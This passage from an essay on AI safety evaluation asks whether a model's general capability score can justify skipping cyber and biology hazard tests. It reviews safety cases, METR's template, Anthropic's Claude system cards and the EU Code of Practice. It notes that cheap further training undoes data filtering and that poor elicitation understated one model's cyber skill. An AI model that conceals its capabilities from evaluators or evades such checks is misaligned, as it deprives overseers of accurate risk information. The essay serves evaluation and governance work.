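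The restriction rules out the protein models and CyberPal but not the small models in Fort's tests, most of which were ordinary general-purpose models. For those, the developer would have to drop the claim that a weak model can't recognise flaws, and defend only the claim that it can't carry out a whole attack. The developer would also have to say which tools the model will have, since the restriction covers only training.

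The main drawback is that the developer now needs evidence about training, which a general score doesn't provide. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The no-exception premise requires a statement like this, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Anthropic evidently didn't think the statement was enough, because it also ran cyber tests on the model and reported four of them in depth.

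Even complete training records might not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces particular capabilities. The line between ordinary and specialist training is also unclear. Most general-purpose models learn from a great deal of code, some of which presumably concerns security, and there is no agreement on how much of it makes a model a specialist.

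#### Training after release

If M's developer publishes its weights, other people can train it further, and "no specialised training" becomes a prediction about what strangers will do.

Further training can cheaply restore abilities that were reduced by filtering the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models on the missing data and recovered almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered language models much harder to change than models with earlier safeguards. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that protection would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

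That condition might be hard to meet. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Assembling the data is less of an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant data is public.

These experiments restored the ability an unfiltered model of the same size would have had. They don't show how far above that level someone could push a weak model. That question matters more for M, because an ordinary model with M's general score should already be well below the cyber threshold.

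#### Testing specially trained versions

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that before release, developers should train a version of each model to be as good as possible at a given dangerous task, and test that version. Otherwise, the essay argues, they will underestimate what the model could do if misused. When the essay appeared, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its published reports contained limited evidence that it was doing it.

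A commenter on the essay objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people later build better tools around it. The author agrees that tools matter, but replies that companies sometimes have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test even those.

For M, following this advice would mean giving a copy intensive cyber training and then the cyber test, which is more work than the test alone, which its developer hoped to skip. But one experiment might cover many models. If a copy of Q, which has a general score of 140, still fell well short of the threshold after intensive cyber training, M should fall short after the same training, as long as the training doesn't help weaker models more than stronger ones. M's developer would then have evidence about specially trained models as well as ordinary ones, and would depend much less on the no-exception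 premise.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models have the same general score of 130 and the same results in mathematics and coding. One learned from a broad mixture of ordinary text and code. The other had less general training, which its developer replaced with reports of software flaws and practice at exploiting them.

The formula predicts that both models will score 12% on the test of known cyberattacks. If about one model in twenty is a specialist, as before, and the residuals in each group follow a normal distribution, reading the training records would raise the specialist's estimated chance of being over the 50% threshold from about 0.8% to about 15%, and lower the ordinary model's to less than 1 in 100,000. Running the cyber test would probably reveal a big difference between the two models in an afternoon.

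O'Brien and colleagues have already built pairs of models much like this for biology. Their filtered and unfiltered models have the same design, the same amount of training and nearly the same results on general tests, so someone who saw only those results couldn't tell which model had learned the hazardous biology.

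## General scores in safety cases, company policies and EU rules

To release M without a cyber test, its developer would have to persuade somebody, such as a regulator or its own safety committee, that the test is unnecessary. Existing policies and rules allow some such arguments. Most let a low general score reduce the testing a model needs, but only alongside other evidence.

### Where a general score would enter a safety case

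According to Clymer and colleagues, an inability argument usually relies on evidence that the model fails proxy tasks even after being trained on them. For example, if the worry is that a model could break into a laboratory's servers, the proxy task might be to find weaknesses in a login system.

The failures are reassuring only if the training would have brought out the ability, if the model won't acquire it later during use, and if the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking up dangerous plans. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some plans. They suggest also trying easier versions of each task, because a model that fails even those is further from being dangerous.

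Goemans and colleagues turn this into a template for cyber risk, in which more specific claims support broader ones. Applied to M, the template might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | M poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model | M helps a non-expert find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software |
| Proxy task | Capture-the-flag puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws |
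| Evaluation | M tries the puzzles alone, and non-experts try them with M's help |
| Result | Neither does as well as a trained beginner in cybersecurity |

A risk model combines an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. Developers pick the easiest combinations, reasoning that an AI model too weak to help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. The template therefore already relies on a modest assumption about general ability, which is reasonable but not always right. In Fort's tests, one small model fully analysed a subtle flaw but failed a much simpler exercise.

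Each step also needs a side-claim, such as that the puzzles are representative of real attacks. The developer lists "defeaters" too, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

For known cyberattacks, M's general score would replace the last two rows of the table. The developer would write that M is likely to get about 12%, with the dependence and no-exception premises as side-claims. The rest of the work would remain, because somebody would still have to show that the puzzles are a good guide to real attacks.

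New kinds of cyberattack have no proxy task, so the score would have to replace that row as well. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring instead, and they ask for evidence that, if a new attack appears, the developer can respond effectively and will revise the safety case. They also point out that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline after release, so its developer has to anticipate more.

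### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers can adapt if their models are well behind the best. Under it, a developer may treat a model as safe to build and release, in terms of catastrophic risk, if it meets three conditions.

1. It scores below a set limit on every one of several general benchmarks, such as MMLU for knowledge and HumanEval for programming.
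2. It scores below a set limit on cheap tests related to particular dangers. These limits should be well below the results of human experts and of frontier models from early 2024.
3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as gene sequences.

A model that fails any of the three needs more intensive testing, and if it turns out to have a dangerous capability, stronger safeguards.

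METR leaves the limits blank but supplies results for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. On eyeballvul, which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in software, the better of the two reference models scored only 14.1%. A limit well below 14% would make it hard to distinguish a weak model from one with no skill, so developers would probably need an easier cyber test.

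The general condition can send a model for further testing even if the model passes the hazard tests, but it can't excuse a model from those tests. The further testing is useful because simple benchmarks are, in METR's words, "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". ProtocolQA, for instance, doesn't show whether a model can keep a long project on track, and low general scores are at least some evidence that it can't. The general condition also offers some protection against dangers for which the developer has no test.

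Requiring a model to score below both the general limits and the hazard limits also reduces the chance of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below each set of limits. If the two errors are independent, it scores below both only 4% of the time. If weak elicitation lowers both sets of scores, the errors will tend to happen together, and in the worst case the chance stays at 20%.

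METR's limits apply to each benchmark separately, whereas in a general capability score, weakness in one area can offset strength in another. A model with poor factual knowledge but excellent programming skills might have a general score of 130, the same as M's, but it would exceed a limit on programming, as it should if the developer is worried about cyberattacks.

M would probably not qualify. METR uses the frontier of early 2024 as its example, and M's score is level with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. A developer could choose a later date, but would have to show that the best models of that date were not dangerous either. Being behind the frontier is reassuring only while the frontier is below the hazard threshold or not far above it. For example, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models on cyber tests and could still build working exploits for Firefox.

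The condition about training data also has a gap, because it covers chemistry and biology but not computer security. A model trained on thousands of reports of software flaws would still meet it, and only the low-effort cyber test could then reveal the problem.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

For models that need the more intensive tests, METR allows a shortcut. A developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that evaluators have already tested. For M, the argument would be:

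1. Q took the cyber test and fell short of the hazard threshold.
2. M has a lower general score than Q.
3. Models rank in the same order on the cyber test as on the general score.
4. Therefore M falls short of the hazard threshold.

Premise 3 is too strong to hold for every pair of models. If general scores and cyber results are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.88, the model with the lower general score would do better on the cyber test about 26% of the time when the general scores are half a standard deviation apart, and about 9% of the time when they are a full standard deviation apart. With a correlation of 0.6, the figures would be about 40% and 30%.

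M's developer only needs to assume that M wouldn't beat Q by more than 22 points, because Q got 27% and the threshold is 50%. The comparison therefore works best when the stronger model scored far below the threshold. If Q had got 48%, even a small departure from the general ranking could put M over the threshold.

The first premise can also be wrong. If testers drew out Q's abilities poorly, the mistake carries over to every model that a developer clears by comparison with Q. Zach Stein-Perlman gives an example in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Meta reported weak results for one of its models on cyber tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

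Q might also be a poor comparison for M. If Q's developer had filtered computer security out of its training data, Q would fail the cyber test for a reason that doesn't apply to M.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which the company released together. Anthropic considered Opus 4 the more capable in general, and both more capable than their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It released Sonnet 4 with the ordinary protections but gave Opus 4 stronger ones, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons.

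Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 directly because comparison with other models could not have cleared it. Opus 4, a stronger model, had not been shown to fall short of the capability threshold for stronger protections, and Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with ordinary protections, was weaker than Sonnet 4. Three of the biology tests have published results for all three models.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
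|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Questions about biological weapons answered better than experts (of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Unusual problems in engineering harmless organisms | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The general ranking correctly predicts the order in the first row, but not in the other two. These reversals are weak evidence against premise 3, because Anthropic considers the grading of the 33 questions unreliable and the gaps in the last row are within the margin of error. Sonnet 4 also did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on a virology test with images, and better than Opus 4 at writing software to help a weaker model with a text-based task. The ranking seems to be a rough guide at best among models this close in general ability.

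Anthropic repeatedly describes Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objects that this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. The objection is clearly right logically, because if Opus 4 is over the threshold, a somewhat weaker model could be over it too. Comparing a model with a stronger one can show that it is below the threshold only if the stronger one is known to be below it.

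The objection is less damaging to Anthropic's decision, which also relied on Sonnet 4's own results, though these weren't conclusive. In one long virology task, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous capability and a score above 80% as a sign of it, with further evaluation needed in between. Sonnet 4 scored 55%, within the range that needed further evaluation, while Opus 4 scored 83%. Anthropic also relied on outside experts, who thought Sonnet 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, and on the uplift trial, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

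AI Lab Watch also criticises Anthropic for not explaining what its thresholds mean. In the uplift trial, Anthropic regarded a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Without an explanation of the limit, outsiders can't tell how reassuring Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 should be.

Anthropic was still testing its smaller models directly in 2026, as its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 5 show.

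### When a new model needs fresh tests

A comparison with an older model becomes less reliable as training methods and tools improve, so policies also need rules about when to test again. METR's template requires a new round of intensive tests when a developer trains a model with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) of the last model tested. It also requires one at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable.

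Neither rule depends on what the new training data contain. A developer could train a model on exploits using little extra compute and might not have to test it again for almost six months. An additional rule requiring new tests after any substantial training on security or biology would fix this.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, is the part of the code that covers dangerous capabilities. Under the code, a developer does a full risk assessment before putting each model on the market. It also runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and investigates further if the results are worrying. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier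 assessment that are still appropriate.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The Code also lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet these conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, its developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
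- The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
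- There are no known differences between the models, for example in design, abilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

This is the comparative argument, with most of its weak points addressed. The condition about benchmarks serves the same purpose as the general ranking, but it applies to every relevant benchmark rather than to an average. If school arithmetic were relevant to a risk, for instance, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not count as similarly safe to Falcon-180B, because it scores 30 points higher on arithmetic, even though their general scores are nearly equal. The condition about known differences is close to the no-exception premise, and heavy training on software flaws would presumably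 violate it for cyber risk. Developers also apply the conditions to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify as similarly safe for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

The main weakness is the choice of reference model. A model released before July 2025 can qualify even if nobody has tested it for the relevant risk. The comparison would then show only that the new model is no more dangerous than an untested one. The condition about reasonable grounds offers some protection, since months or years of use without serious harm is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

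M's developer might also struggle to find a suitable reference model. Q would be a good candidate if the same company had built it. If a rival built Q and kept its details private, M's developer would know Q's scores but not enough about its training or safeguards.

A developer whose model qualifies as similarly safe need not bring in independent evaluators before release or give outsiders free access for testing afterwards. But the Code's requirement that developers run their own state-of-the-art evaluations has no exception for similarly safe models, so the developer can't use the comparison to skip the cyber test.

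If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time if the new model has the same dangerous capability, although the developer's other duties, such as monitoring, continue.

The Code separately exempts developers from its requirements for protecting a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. The likely reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. That holds if the open-weight model is better at everything dangerous. If "inferior" meant only a lower general score, the exemption could leave a specialised hacking model unprotected.

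### Models that the EU rules leave out

General ability matters most earlier, in deciding which models the extra duties cover. The AI Act applies them to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 basic computing operations.

The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to consider thresholds based on capability and to let developers contest the presumption. If M's training passed the threshold, M's low general score would be the obvious evidence for its developer to offer against the presumption.

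*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how regulators could measure these capabilities. It appears in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It proposes combining benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond into one general capability score, with weights from principal component analysis, and comparing that score with a threshold based on a reference model. It also proposes updating the method every six months. The score would have legal consequences, since a model below the threshold could escape the extra duties altogether.

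The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, so its extra duties don't cover dangers that weaker models already pose. Exempting weaker models from those duties therefore doesn't imply that they are harmless. But if M were exempt, its developer might easily treat the exemption as evidence of safety.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Such a model might score poorly on general benchmarks yet help people carry out cyberattacks, an ability those benchmarks often don't measure. The paper supports this with reasoning but doesn't document a case of a weak model that was dangerous. Its reasoning also combines what a model can do with what it tends to do, and general scores measure only the first.

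Vanschoren recommends starting with a cheap test of general capability because thorough safety testing is expensive. Every model would get this test, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of human control. Models with low scores and no warning signs would generally need no further tests, unless they were designed for or used in sensitive fields.

This proposal fits poorly with the warning about weak models, because M's low general score could exempt it from every cyber and biology test even though M might be one of the exceptions Vanschoren describes. METR's template handles this better by requiring a quick test for each danger as well as low general scores. Adding one short cyber test and one short biology test to Vanschoren's first stage would fix much of the problem with little extra work.

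Vanschoren is right that mistakes in both directions matter. If the rules cover too many models, they burden small companies and slow useful work, and if they cover too few, serious dangers go unexamined.

### How strong the evidence has to be

No amount of evidence makes it certain that M is safe, so someone must decide how much is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the amount needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

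For M, the two possible mistakes are releasing a dangerous model and running a test that wasn't needed. If a failed test would lead the developer to prevent the harm, skipping the test makes sense only when

chance that M is dangerous × chance that the test would reveal it × expected harm < cost of the test

Suppose the test costs $200,000, including the cost of delay, and would reveal a dangerous model 90% of the time. Suppose releasing a dangerous M would carry a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. The test is worth running if M has more than about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. M's chance of being over the threshold was about 0.07% if general scores have a correlation of 0.88 with cyber results, and about 2.9% if the correlation is 0.6. The developer should therefore run the test only in the second case.

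If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the break-even chance falls to about 0.02%, and the developer should run the test in both cases. M's general score and the evidence behind it haven't changed, but they are no longer good enough to justify skipping the test.

Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does by comparing the likelihood of each hazard with its severity. A single cut-off on the general score therefore won't suit every danger. If the worst biological attack would be far deadlier than the worst cyberattack, a developer should need a lower general score, or better supporting evidence, to skip the biology test than to skip the cyber test.

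The developer is also badly placed to make this calculation alone. It pays for the tests, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack, so it has an incentive to skip too many of them. Goemans and colleagues assume that before the developer writes the safety case, somebody else has weighed the model's benefits and decided what level of risk is acceptable.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. M's developer could report a 0.07% chance of danger and leave the decision to a regulator. But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. The 0.07% depends on a correlation taken from a different kind of task, and a regulator who didn't know this might rely on the figure far too heavily.

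Heather Douglas later argued that the same problem arises earlier in research, such as when scientists decide how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample in a study of a toxic chemical. Evaluators of AI models make similar choices. Anthropic saved several versions of each model during training and gave its decision-makers every version's scores, which made it less likely to overlook a dangerous ability. But in the test on engineering harmless organisms, it used Sonnet 4's average score of 0.37 instead of the 0.74 the model got when graders counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. The choice is defensible, but it makes false reassurance more likely if some attackers can tell.

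### A safety argument for M

M's developer can make a reasonable case for skipping the full cyber test if it uses the general score as one of several pieces of evidence. The case should be narrow, perhaps claiming only that M, offered as an online service with private weights, doesn't reach the hazard threshold for known cyberattacks. The developer would need to show the following.

1. Q, which has a general score of 140, got 27% on the full test, well below the threshold of 50%. The same testers succeeded in getting R to carry out attacks, and a copy of Q with intensive cyber training also fell short.
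2. M's general score is 130, and M did worse than Q on every relevant benchmark that both have taken.
3. M did no better than Q on a short, cheap set of cyber puzzles.
4. M's training data contain no more material on computer security than Q's, and M's users have no tools that Q lacked in testing.
5. The developer monitors how people use M, will test it again after any important change, and can withdraw it.

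The general score is modest evidence for the second point. It lowers the chance that M's results on the short puzzles were a fluke, and it is some evidence about longer attacks that the puzzles don't cover. If M had a general score of 150 but the same puzzle results, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the puzzles had missed something and to run the full test.

A good safety case also specifies what would defeat it.

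| Discovery or change | Why it matters | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| M beats Q on a relevant benchmark | M may not rank below Q on cyber skill | Give M the full test |
| M's training data include many reports of software flaws | M is not an ordinary model | Give M the full test |
| Q's training data had computer security filtered out | Q's failure reveals little about M | Compare M with another model |
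| Better tools raise Q's result to 45% | Q no longer has a comfortable margin | Test M with the same tools |
| People can do serious harm with a model that scores 30% | The threshold is too high, and Q is only 3 points below the new one | Give M the full test |
| An ordinary model with a general score below 140 crosses the threshold | The dependence premise is false at this level | Test every model cleared by this argument |
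| The developer decides to publish M's weights | It can no longer monitor or withdraw M | Test specially trained copies of M before release |

The developer may not look very hard for these problems. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" setting out how the model could cause a disaster, and that regulators consider it alongside the safety case, much as a court hears both sides in a trial. They also suggest that auditors keep checking the safety case after release and revoke approval if it no longer holds.

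The argument covers neither laboratory help with biological weapons nor new kinds of cyberattack, because Q has not taken a test of either.
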